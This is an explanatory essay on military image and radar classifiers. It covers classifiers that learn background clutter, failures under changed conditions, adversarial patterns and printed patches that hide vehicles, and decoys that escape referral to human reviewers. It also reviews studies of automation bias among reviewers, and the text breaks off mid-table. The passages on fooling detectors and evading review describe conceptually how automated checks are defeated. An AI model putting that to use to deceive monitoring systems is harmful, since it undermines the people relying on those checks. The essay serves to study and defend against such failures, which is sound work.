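From 20 June 2026, Russia banned light aircraft and civilian drones over Moscow and parts of the surrounding regions. Scheduled and charter flights can continue. Meduza's *Russia bans light aircraft and civilian drone flights around Moscow* (2026) gives the official reason as "flight safety". People in Russian aviation speculated that the Kolomna crash had prompted the restrictions, according to Hromadske, though the head of a parachuting school blamed Ukrainian drone attacks.

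A ban like this works by raising the base rate of drones. Suppose that 5 drones and 20 light aircraft fly low and slowly through an area in a day, so that 20% of such tracks are drones. If the ban leaves one light aircraft, the share rises to 83%. The defenders will make fewer fatal mistakes in total, even with the same radar.

A civil aircraft that is still flying is probably in more danger than before, because air-defence crews have better reason to assume it is a drone. Hromadske lists exemptions for air ambulances and crop-dusters, some of which routinely fly low and slowly. They need a reliable way to tell the air defences where they are, even more than they did when many similar aircraft were flying.

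A ban on private flying still leaves military aircraft in the sky. On 1 October 2026, a Russian Su-35 fighter shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter in the Voronezh region, killing its crew of three, according to pro-war Russian Telegram channels cited in The Insider's *Three killed after Russian Su-35 downs Mi-8 helicopter in Voronezh Region* (2026). The channels say the pilot mistook the helicopter for a drone, and one says it happened during a large drone attack. Pro-war channels had little reason to invent a Russian blunder, and Ukrainian sources also reported the loss. Before this incident, Kyiv Post's article on Koshkin reported that The Insider had counted at least 17 Russian aircraft lost to friendly fire since 2022.

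## Image classifiers trained on data, and how look-alikes mislead them

A drone with a camera still needs software to label what the camera records. Most such software now uses a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Networks can label more than 99% of test images correctly when those images resemble the ones they learned from, but they can fail badly when the images differ. One network's accuracy fell from 97% to 23% when vehicles appeared in unfamiliar surroundings.

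### How a network learns a label

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. A radar image of 128 by 128 points has 16,384 numbers. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers and produces one score for each label on its list, such as "tank" or "truck". The scores depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers it multiplies by, which often number in the tens of millions.

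Classifiers usually turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of label i is

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

During training, the program checks how much probability the network assigned to the correct label. It then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network responds to the patterns of points that make up houses or people, as MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) explains.

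Training strengthens any feature that helps the network separate the labels, whether or not that feature belongs to the object. Nobody programs the network to use the gun barrel or the wheels.

Older air-defence software follows explicit if-then rules, which engineers can trace afterwards, as the American advocacy group ARI notes in an April 2026 policy paper. British investigators could therefore examine Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles and conclude that they were too broad. A neural network contains no such rules, so its developers have to experiment to find out what it relies on. They cannot test every possible image, which Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* as a basic obstacle to checking these systems before use.

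### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

The clearest example of a network using the wrong feature comes from radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes recorded along an aircraft's or satellite's path into a detailed picture of the ground, and it works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, surrounded by a grainy texture from the soil and grass, called clutter.

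For more than 25 years, researchers have tested SAR classifiers on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicle types. In the standard test, a classifier learns from images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and labels images taken at 15 degrees. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on 3,671 of these images and tested it on 3,203 others. He then repeated the experiment with the centre of every image blacked out, so the network never saw a vehicle. He did the same with ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types.

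| What the network saw, in training and testing | Accuracy on MSTAR | Accuracy on ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Only the background | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Only the vehicle and the ground close to it | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 10% | 2.5% |

A network can identify the vehicle in nearly three out of four MSTAR images using only the border of ground around it.

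Part of the explanation lies in how the images were taken. A table in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) covers a version of MSTAR with eleven target types. For each type, it lists one serial number and the same collection and scene for the training and test images. The network is therefore tested on the same individual vehicle it was trained on, in the same place.

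The scene alone cannot account for 73%, though, because the table contains only two scenes. A network that recognised only the scene would do best by guessing the most common type in each scene, which would be right about 17% of the time. The rest must come from finer differences, perhaps in the patch of ground under each vehicle. According to Shaya, the collection details that might settle this are not public.

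His experiment shows that the background contains enough information to identify most vehicles. It doesn't show that a network trained on whole images uses that information, since the vehicle alone is enough for 98.5% accuracy. Older experiments he reviews test this more directly. Belloni and colleagues removed the background clutter from the images given to a network that scored 98% on whole images, and its accuracy fell to 33%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the network wasn't trained on images with blacked-out ground. Geng and colleagues instead swapped in different clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. This is probably better evidence, because the altered images still looked like radar images.

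Researchers have known about the problem since 2004, but the benchmark gives them little incentive to fix it. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) points out that a network can learn the clutter without losing test accuracy when the training and test images have the same backgrounds.

Pretraining on more radar images did not solve the problem either. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images. It matched his first network on whole MSTAR images but scored 79.2% from the background alone, about six points higher than the first network. His paper is a single-author preprint, but he ran every experiment three times and published the code.

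### When conditions change

A network that has learned features of the ground should do badly when the ground changes. Such a change is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on. ATRNet-STAR allows a direct test because it has radar images of the vehicles in several settings. Shaya trained networks on the two simplest settings, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on images from a factory area, a town and woodland.

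| What the network saw | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the vehicle and the ground close to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by eight percentage points, so the background was misleading the network there. But accuracy still fell by 64 percentage points when the network saw only the vehicle and its close surroundings. The vehicles themselves may not have caused most of that loss, because the "vehicle only" images included much more than the vehicle. Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide, while the box around a typical vehicle is 45 pixels wide, so about two thirds of the square lies outside the box.

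The radar's viewing angle also affects accuracy. Networks trained at one angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle, but averaged 58% at angles 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees, and 26% at 45 degrees.

Accuracy drops similarly on photographs. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for finding objects and labelling them correctly, was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles of seven types and 56.8 on camouflaged vehicles of the same types. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were close to the camera and still easy to see, but the detector had difficulty telling similar types apart once branches or nets covered the details. The two tests used different photographs, so camouflage may not explain the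 whole difference.

This has reportedly happened in military use. Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, initially had training data only from American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Maven was of little use for monitoring refugees there until its developers added images of Ukraine. ARI takes this from a podcast interview about the project and gives no error rates.

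Vision-language models learn from huge collections of pictures and text, so few conditions may be new to them. Alblas and colleagues tested one on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. They gave the model no extra training and asked it only for broad types, such as truck or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, depending on video quality. Even the higher scores may overstate its ability, because the videos were public and could have been in its training data.

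Other tests of these models give mixed results. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that they are highly sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling, which alters an image's pixel grid. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds them fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, presumably because their training images often contained such damage. Both findings can be true if a model handles the kinds of change its training data included.

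Routine image damage may matter less than the dramatic examples suggest. In *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025), an aerial-image detector averaged 69.0 mAP across 12 common types of image corruption, 4.4 lower than on clean images. Bad weather and sensor noise are predictable, so developers can train for them, but an opponent can change their camouflage.

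### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known story of people evading a trained detector comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robotic system to detect people approaching an infantry squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot without being detected.

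All eight Marines evaded the AI security camera, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled as they hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he approached. None of them looked like the walking people the system had learned to recognise.

Scharre's source was Phil Root, a DARPA official. DARPA (2019) confirms that Root managed the programme, Squad X, and that it held a field test with Marines at Twentynine Palms in California, but not that the box incident happened at that test. Root had little reason to invent a failure of his own programme, but the details rest on his recollection alone, and they change in retelling. WashU (2023), from Washington University in St. Louis, gives the distance as 300 yards. Futurism based its article on excerpts from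 the book that a journalist had posted on Twitter, so the number of articles adds nothing to the evidence.

The story also lacks a baseline, the share of Marines the system detected when they walked normally. The eight attempts weren't independent, since some Marines went in pairs and all may have learned from watching the system for days. If they had been independent, we could say with 95% confidence that such tricks worked at least 63% of the time.

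Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023, let alone now. A newer detector might well recognise a somersaulting person. The box is a different problem, because a program that detects people may correctly find none in a picture of a cardboard box. A sentry would have wondered why the box was moving. Software that raised an alarm for any approaching object would probably have caught the two Marines as well, but with more false alarms.

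### Patterns calculated to cause an error

The Marines had to guess what the system would miss, but someone with access to a network can calculate it. Training calculates how to adjust the network's weights to reduce an error, and the same mathematics can be used to calculate how to adjust an image to increase it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

Very small changes to an image can be enough to change its label because there are so many points to change. If a barely visible change to one point moves the score for "tank" by 0.001, random changes to all 16,384 points would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.13. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, it moves by about 16, which is easily enough to change the label.

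MIT Technology Review reported an early demonstration in which four MIT researchers made a model turtle that a network labelled as a rifle from almost any angle. For radar images, *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that five standard attacks on eight classifiers trained on MSTAR succeeded 70% to 73% of the time on average. A classifier that labelled 99% of unaltered images correctly would label only about 30% correctly after such an attack.

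Those figures are for an attacker who knows everything about the network and can edit the finished radar image. An enemy with a vehicle in a field can't edit the image and would have to change how the vehicle reflects radar. The figures are better evidence of how fragile the classifiers are than of how often an attack would work in war.

Attacks with printed patterns are more realistic. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studies patterns that stop an overhead camera's software from detecting a car. The attacker can change only a patch on the car, and the pattern has to keep working when the light and viewing angle change.

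Experts disagree about whether people can catch such attacks. ARI argues for keeping a human involved partly because people recognise manipulation that algorithms miss. Hava Siegelmann, who ran a DARPA programme on the subject, told MIT Technology Review that these attacks are dangerous because people cannot identify them. Both can be right, depending on what the person sees. Anyone who looks at the turtle will call it a turtle, but someone who receives only the label "rifle" has no reason to doubt it. The hidden car is even harder to catch. A decoy drone at least appears on the screen, but an analyst who checks only the objects the software reports will never look at a car it missed.

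### Known labels for unfamiliar vehicles

A classifier can go wrong without any attack when it is given an image of something it has no label for. The softmax formula divides 100% of the probability among the existing labels, so the network assigns one of them whatever the image shows.

A classifier can give a label a high probability even when the label fits poorly. Suppose a network's scores for tank, truck and bulldozer are 5, 1 and 0. Softmax gives "tank" a probability of 97.6%. If an unfamiliar vehicle matches all three types much less well and scores 1, −3 and −4, the probability of "tank" is still 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

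Shaya ran an experiment close to this situation. He trained networks on radar images of ATRNet-STAR's 40 vehicle types taken at 15 degrees and tested them on images taken at 60 degrees. The networks labelled 22.4% of the images correctly. He then added training images at 60 degrees for 30 of the types but not for the other ten. Accuracy on those ten fell to 9.0%, and the networks labelled 89.5% of the images of them as one of the other 30. Apparently the networks had learned to assign images taken at 60 degrees to the types they had been trained on at that angle.

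This result makes the system hard to judge from its output. Accuracy on the 30 types was 68.6%, so the network would seem reasonably competent at 60 degrees, and nothing in its output would show the gap on the other ten types.

Shaya calls the wrong labels confident, but he published only label counts, without the probabilities attached to them. The ten types were not entirely new to the networks, because the training data included them at 15 degrees. Accuracy on a type wholly absent from training would be zero, because its name would not be on the list of possible labels.

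### What the defences gain

More varied training data is the most direct remedy for distribution shift, but photographs of camouflaged vehicles are scarce. Stein and colleagues used image-generating software to add camouflage to ordinary photographs of vehicles. For comparison, they drew black bars across the photographs, which hid parts of the vehicles without looking like camouflage. The table gives the mAP scores on real camouflaged vehicles when altered images made up a quarter of the training set.

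| Added to the training photographs | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Generated camouflage | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Generated camouflage, after training the generator on real examples | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

The generated camouflage recovered about 44% of the 30 points the detector had lost, without reducing its score on uncamouflaged vehicles. Black bars alone recovered almost 20%, so part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

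The method helped with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering, only after the researchers had trained the generator on 14 real examples. Developers therefore need to know in advance what kind of camouflage to expect, and an opponent can introduce a different kind. The test also used one detector and only 303 photographs showing camouflage.

More varied training data doesn't always improve accuracy. Shaya found that, with a fixed number of radar images, training at two or three angles did not make a network more accurate at an angle it hadn't seen. Its accuracy there depended on how close the nearest training angle was.

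Adversarial training addresses calculated patterns. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst error that an attacker could cause within a set limit:

minimise the average of max L(x′), over all x′ within ε of x

Here x is a training image, x′ an altered version of it, L the error and ε the largest change allowed. For radar images, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR* (a different project with the same name), set ε at about 3% of the brightness range for each point. This training exposes the network to faint changes spread over the whole image, but not to a bold patch that changes a few points a great deal.

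Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that adversarial training often requires a larger network, which is a problem on a small satellite. They shrank theirs by up to 18 times while keeping its robustness within a chosen tolerance. According to Wang and colleagues, adversarial training can also cut accuracy on unaltered images by up to 20%.

Their own method avoids the heavy computation. During training, they black out everything except the cars and put patches of random points on them. They later mix in ordinary images so that the network doesn't learn to treat anything that isn't black as a car. The detector's confidence in unaltered cars stayed above 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and tests with printed patches confirmed the gain. But these figures measure confidence rather than the share of cars detected,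 and the main experiments used one stationary camera pointed at a street.

Earlier defences give reason for caution. Compressing images before classification seemed to remove calculated patterns until researchers designed attacks that accounted for it. Another defence had a mathematical guarantee but failed against several patches at once or a single large one. Stopping attacks by people who didn't know about a defence is not enough to show that it works.

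Combining sensors is attractive because a pattern printed to fool a camera may not affect a radar. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, Jatho and Kroll (2022) call it an open question whether combining sensors makes a system harder to deceive. A second sensor complicates the attacker's task but also gives the attacker more inputs to manipulate.

The rule for combining the sensors strongly affects both missed targets and false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a pattern hides a vehicle from the camera 70% of the time, while a radar with independent errors misses it 10% of the time. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the system misses 7% of such vehicles. If both have to agree, it misses 73%, which is worse than the camera alone. But the first rule causes more false alarms. If each sensor wrongly flags 5% of harmless vehicles, the pair flags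 almost 10%.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs would help with vehicles that aren't on the list. A threshold on the softmax probability is not enough, since the familiar and unfamiliar vehicles both got 97.6%. The raw scores contain more information, since the best score was 5 for the familiar vehicle and 1 for the unfamiliar one, but how well they work as a warning depends on the network.

Shaya suggests a simpler check that doesn't require a better network. The angle at which the radar took each image is known, so the system can compare it with the angles of the training images for every candidate type and send the case to an analyst if the gap is large. He has not tested the rule, but his results suggest it would catch many errors. Accuracy on types missing from the library fell from 68.6% at a gap of 15 degrees to 9.0% at 45 degrees. The check would not catch a new type of vehicle or new camouflage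 seen from a familiar angle.

Developers can also look for weaknesses before anyone uses the system. Alblas and colleagues had vision-language models group test images by their surroundings and describe each group, so that a tester could see, for example, that errors were more common in snow. The method identified blur and other faults that the researchers had added to pictures of dogs. On images of military vehicles, its descriptions overlapped so much that the researchers did not recommend fully automatic testing.

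### Where a trained classifier does better than a person

There is still a strong case for using these systems, largely because sensors collect more data than analysts can review. As an Air Force intelligence officer in Afghanistan, Michael Kanaan worked with a sensor that could reveal camouflaged tanks and bomb-making. He told MIT Technology Review that analysts often could not get through its data in time. Suppose analysts have time to watch a tenth of the footage and notice 95% of the vehicles in it. They find 9.5% of all the vehicles. A network that examines all the footage and finds 70% of the vehicles finds more than seven times as many, even though it is worse on any given image.

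A network may also be more accurate on routine images. General Mike Murray, who then led the U.S. Army's Futures Command, said a gunner might need to score 90% on a flash-card test of vehicle types, and he couldn't imagine a trained system failing to beat that. Jatho and Kroll accept that networks can outperform people on such tests, but they object that people cope far better with a dirty lens or a broken video feed, and that training a network on one kind of distortion doesn't help it with others. Networks also tend to lose accuracy on new test images from the same source, while people don't.

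That leaves the question of how often an image is unusual. Jatho and Kroll imagine a machine that is right 98% of the time and a trained person who is right 88% of the time. Treat those as the figures for routine images, and suppose that on unusual ones the machine is right 30% of the time and the person 80%. If u is the share of unusual images, the machine does better overall when

98 − 68u > 88 − 8u

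which means when fewer than one image in six is unusual. At one in 20, the machine scores 94.6% and the person 87.6%. At one in two, the machine scores 64% and the person 84%.

In peacetime surveillance of a familiar area, the share may well stay below one in six, and a commander who insisted on human labels would get worse results. In a war, the opponent can partly control that share, and a change in it may not show up in the machine's record on last month's images.

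## Referring doubtful cases to a person

A trained classifier tends to do better than a person on routine images and worse on unusual ones, so one arrangement is to let the classifier label an image when it gives the label a high probability and send the rest to a person. Engineers call a refusal to label a case abstention. Abstention suits blurred images and odd viewing angles but suits decoys much less well. A classifier that mistakes a decoy for a target usually gives that label a high probability, so the case never reaches a person. When a doubtful case does reach someone, that person often has only the measurements that left it in doubt.

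### How a classifier abstains

The oldest method is Chow's rule, named after the computer scientist C. K. Chow. It adds a third option to the first section's rule for when to fire. Suppose that firing at a harmless object costs 100, holding fire on a threat also costs 100, and referring the case costs 10 in time and attention. If p is again the probability of a threat, referral is the cheapest of the three when

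10% < p < 90%

This assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs 20% of the time, each referral carries a further expected loss of 20, and the range shrinks to between 30% and 70%. A less reliable reviewer should therefore receive fewer cases. The rule also needs p to be accurate. The unfamiliar vehicle in the previous section got a softmax probability of 97.6%, so Chow's rule would not have referred it.

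Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set, such as "tank or truck". Developers keep some labelled images out of training. For each one, they score how poorly the true label fits, for example as 1 minus the probability that the network gave it. With 99 scores, they take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff. The system refers the image to a person if the set has more than one label or none.

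The set will contain the true label at least 90% of the time. This is because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, which produces larger sets. But the new image must be interchangeable with the calibration images, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, and this assumption fails when an opponent builds a new decoy after the calibration.

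Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average across all objects. If 95% of objects are airliners and 5% are missiles, the sets could omit the right label for every missile and still meet a 95% guarantee. Developers can fix this by calibrating each type separately, if they have enough examples of missiles.

The guarantee also applies to all images on average, so the error rate can be higher among the labels that nobody reviews. Suppose half of all images get a set of two labels that always includes the right one, and the rest get a single label. At 90% coverage, all the errors fall among the single labels, so one in five of them is wrong.

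A third approach, learning to defer, trains the system on people's past answers as well as the true labels, so that it can estimate whether the network or a person is more likely to be right about each case. For example, the system refers vehicles under snow if the network is right about them 80% of the time and people 95%, but it keeps another group if the network is right 55% of the time and people 50%. A rule that referred everything below 70% confidence would do the opposite with both groups. Developers need people's answers to many cases, though, and those answers may come from reviewers who were better rested than the ones who receive the referrals.

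### What referral gains and what it costs

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of cases with 99% accuracy, and would be right about 60% of the remainder. If it labelled everything, its accuracy would be

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 95.1%

If people take the remainder and get 70% of it right, overall accuracy becomes

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 96.1%

When people review 100 of 1,000 cases, the total number of right answers rises by ten, only because people score ten percentage points higher than the machine on hard cases. Of the 39 errors left, 30 are in cases that a person reviewed. Reviewers who scored 50% would lower overall accuracy to 94.1%.

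A system that handles 600 objects an hour at these rates produces 60 referrals. At an average of two minutes each, these take 120 minutes of work every hour, which fully occupies two people. But two would not be enough, because referrals arrive in clumps. The table uses the standard queueing model, in which referrals arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution.

| Reviewers | Referrals that have to wait | Average wait |
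|---|---|---|
| 2 | Almost all | Keeps growing |
| 3 | 44% | 53 seconds |
| 4 | 17% | 10 seconds |

A 53-second wait would have used up nearly all of the minute that the Patriot crew had in 2003 before shooting down the Tornado, leaving almost no time for the review itself. The reviewers' workload also rises at bad moments, such as when new camouflage appears. If the camouflage makes the classifier refer 30% of cases instead of 10%, handling the 180 referrals an hour would take six people.

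People may also dislike the work, which affects how well they do it. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure accuracy, and a wrong exam grade is much less serious than a wrong shot, but an air-defence reviewer with a full queue also has too many cases and too little time.

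### Why referral misses a good decoy

Referring cases to a person when the classifier's confidence is low catches objects whose measurements fall between known types. But the maker of a good decoy tries to match a real target's typical measurements. The closer the match, the higher the probability the classifier gives to "target", and the less likely the system is to refer the decoy.

If 50 such decoys are added to the 1,000 cases in the example, and the classifier labels all of them as targets with high confidence, the accuracy of its own labels falls from 99% to 93.8% (891 right out of 950), and overall accuracy falls to 91.5%. The reviewers still receive the same 100 cases, so nothing in their work shows that accuracy has fallen. When a real target is disguised as a decoy, the classifier makes the opposite error and confidently labels it harmless, and the reviewers never see that case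 either.

A classifier tends not to refer a new kind of decoy to a reviewer. Training it on examples of the decoy can change that, but the reviewer may still be unable to tell the decoy from a warhead. Suppose the developers know that an attacker sends one warhead with every ten perfect decoys. A well-calibrated classifier then gives each object a 9% probability of being the warhead, and if missing the warhead would do enough harm, it refers all eleven. A reviewer who sees only the same measurements cannot pick out the warhead, because a warhead and a decoy are equally likely to produce them (a likelihood ratio of 1).

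That leaves imperfect decoys, where referral can help. It can also help with new decoys if the system refers some cases for reasons other than low confidence. If 50 of 950 confident labels belong to new decoys, auditing a random 5% of the labels has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The audit would take about 48 reviews, or an hour and a half of one person's time. If it finishes after missiles have been fired at the other decoys, it is too late to recall them, but the defence could still learn that a new decoy is in use, provided the auditor has some way to recognise it.

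### What the reviewer has to add

Suppose the classifier gives a track a 50% probability of being a target. A second look at the same radar return leaves the probability near 50%. If the reviewer telephones an air traffic centre and gets an answer that favours one possibility by a likelihood ratio of 19, the probability moves to 95% or 5%, depending on which. Here, being able to get new information may well help a reviewer more than being careful.

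The reviewer might instead use a sensor that measures a different property, send an IFF query or a radio call, or wait. Waiting works if the object does something informative in the meantime, as the Tornado probably would have done by changing its flight path. It is less useful for telling a balloon from the warhead beside it, because the balloon will look much the same a minute later.

A person can sometimes improve on a network's judgement even from the same image. The mathematical limit applies to the best possible use of the measurements, which neither people nor networks necessarily achieve. A network that has learned to recognise the ground under a vehicle leaves information about the vehicle unused, and a person may notice it. But this advantage comes from the classifier's flaws, and it disappears when the decoy matches the target in the image.

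The 70% in the worked example therefore needs a note saying what information the reviewers had. If an organisation measured it with reviewers who had flight plans and a working radio, it does not apply to a reviewer who has neither. Faas and colleagues cite earlier work that lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. A reviewer who has no outside information and faces a good decoy can meet every requirement except the knowledge.

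### Whether people accept wrong advice

A reviewer who has useful information may still defer to the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

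After most answers, the participant received a recommendation. The survey attributed it to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. About half the recommendations were wrong, whatever the description. Participants then changed their answers 23% of the time.

Familiarity with AI affected how often people changed an answer on an AI's advice. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn relate this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

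The differences are modest, and the study counted changes of answer whether or not the advice was right. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser, so a high rate of switching isn't necessarily automation bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring the bias itself. They gave the same task to 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared the groups on the easier rounds, in which a careful look could settle the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores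 and attitudes to AI predicts rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI may explain the gap between cadets and civilians. That would fit Hawley's view that people who supervise automation need deep training, but the study cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, the two surveys were three years apart, and the civilians came from nine countries.

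The cadets were more influenced by a well-tested adviser, changing 8.5% of their answers after its advice, compared with 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. This was sensible, but it didn't help them in the experiment because both sources were wrong equally often. It also wouldn't help them against a new decoy, since the adviser would have been tested before the decoy appeared.

The paper's other main result is that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make too little trust a far bigger problem than too much. That figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But they counted 1,592 trials, and there would have been only about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice in total (702 people, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine conditions). They seem to have included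 people who already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a project for the Australian Army that gave trainee officers a task closer to a real decision to fire. The cadets operated a simulated remote gun, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series of video clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. Text on the screen labelled the scene correctly, labelled it wrongly or was absent.

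In the first round, 54 cadets watched clear footage and made the right decision 77.6% of the time. The labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for the cadets to need the labels, so they dimmed and blurred it for a second group of 27. Accuracy fell to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

With 27 people, the study could easily have missed a large effect. For the blurred clips of the cabin with a man in military clothing carrying a rifle, the researchers' model estimated that cadets would decide correctly 87% of the time with a wrong label and 70% with no label. Even that 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and it is hard to see why a wrong label would help.

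The labels were also wrong half the time when they appeared, and many cadets said they stopped trusting them after the first mistake. People might respond very differently to a system that is right 99% of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies.

The camera is better evidence about look-alikes than the labels are. Cadets often shot the person holding the camera, which had an unusual shape. In clear footage of a man in military clothing, the model estimated that they would decide correctly 94% of the time when he held a rifle and 32% when he held the camera. They would therefore shoot the man with the camera about two times in three, and about four times in five in the blurred footage.

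Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless write that the cadets hesitated to shoot. They report 96.1% accuracy when the right decision was to hold fire and 68.9% when it was to shoot. Those figures are incompatible with the model's estimates for the camera. They make sense if they are grouped by what the cadets chose, so that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. According to the chart's caption, the results are indeed grouped by the participant's decision.

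On that reading, nearly a third of the shots in clear footage were at harmless people. The cadets were mostly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, so asking them to refer doubtful cases to a superior would have caught few of these errors.

### Missing what is rare

Most studies of advice give people plenty of targets to find, but a reviewer on a quiet night may see none for hours. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues showed that searchers missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of images did.

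People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from non-targets (lower sensitivity) or because they demand more evidence before saying "present" (a stricter criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ significantly from novices.

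The true shift may be smaller than estimated. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the eligible results because the others lacked the data needed. The shift was also larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. Most reviewers of air tracks don't get such quick feedback, so their shift may be smaller.

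Some shift is what Bayes' rule recommends. A reviewer who wants the lowest expected cost should raise the alarm when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)]

If the base rate drops from 50% to 1%, the first bracket rises from 1 to 99, so the evidence has to be 99 times as strong. But if a miss is also 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two brackets cancel, and the reviewer should raise the alarm as readily as someone who sees threats half the time and considers both errors equally bad. A reviewer who adjusts for how rare threats are, but not for how bad it is to miss one, would raise the alarm too rarely.

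Reviewers see errors more often in referred cases than in a random audit of confident labels. In the worked example, the classifier would have mislabelled 40% of the cases it refers, whereas only 1% of its confident labels are wrong before the new decoys appear. When targets were that rare, searchers in Wolfe and colleagues' study missed 30% of them. So the audit that might reveal a new decoy puts reviewers in the conditions where people miss most. It is uncertain how far a result about searching images applies to checking labels, but nothing in the meta-analysis suggests that experienced staff would avoid the problem.

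### Four ways to arrange the review

An organisation can reduce some of these errors by how it arranges the review, but this takes more time. The table shows the extra work for the unit with 60 referrals an hour, on top of its 120 minutes, estimated from invented assumptions.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Extra work per hour |
|---|---|---|
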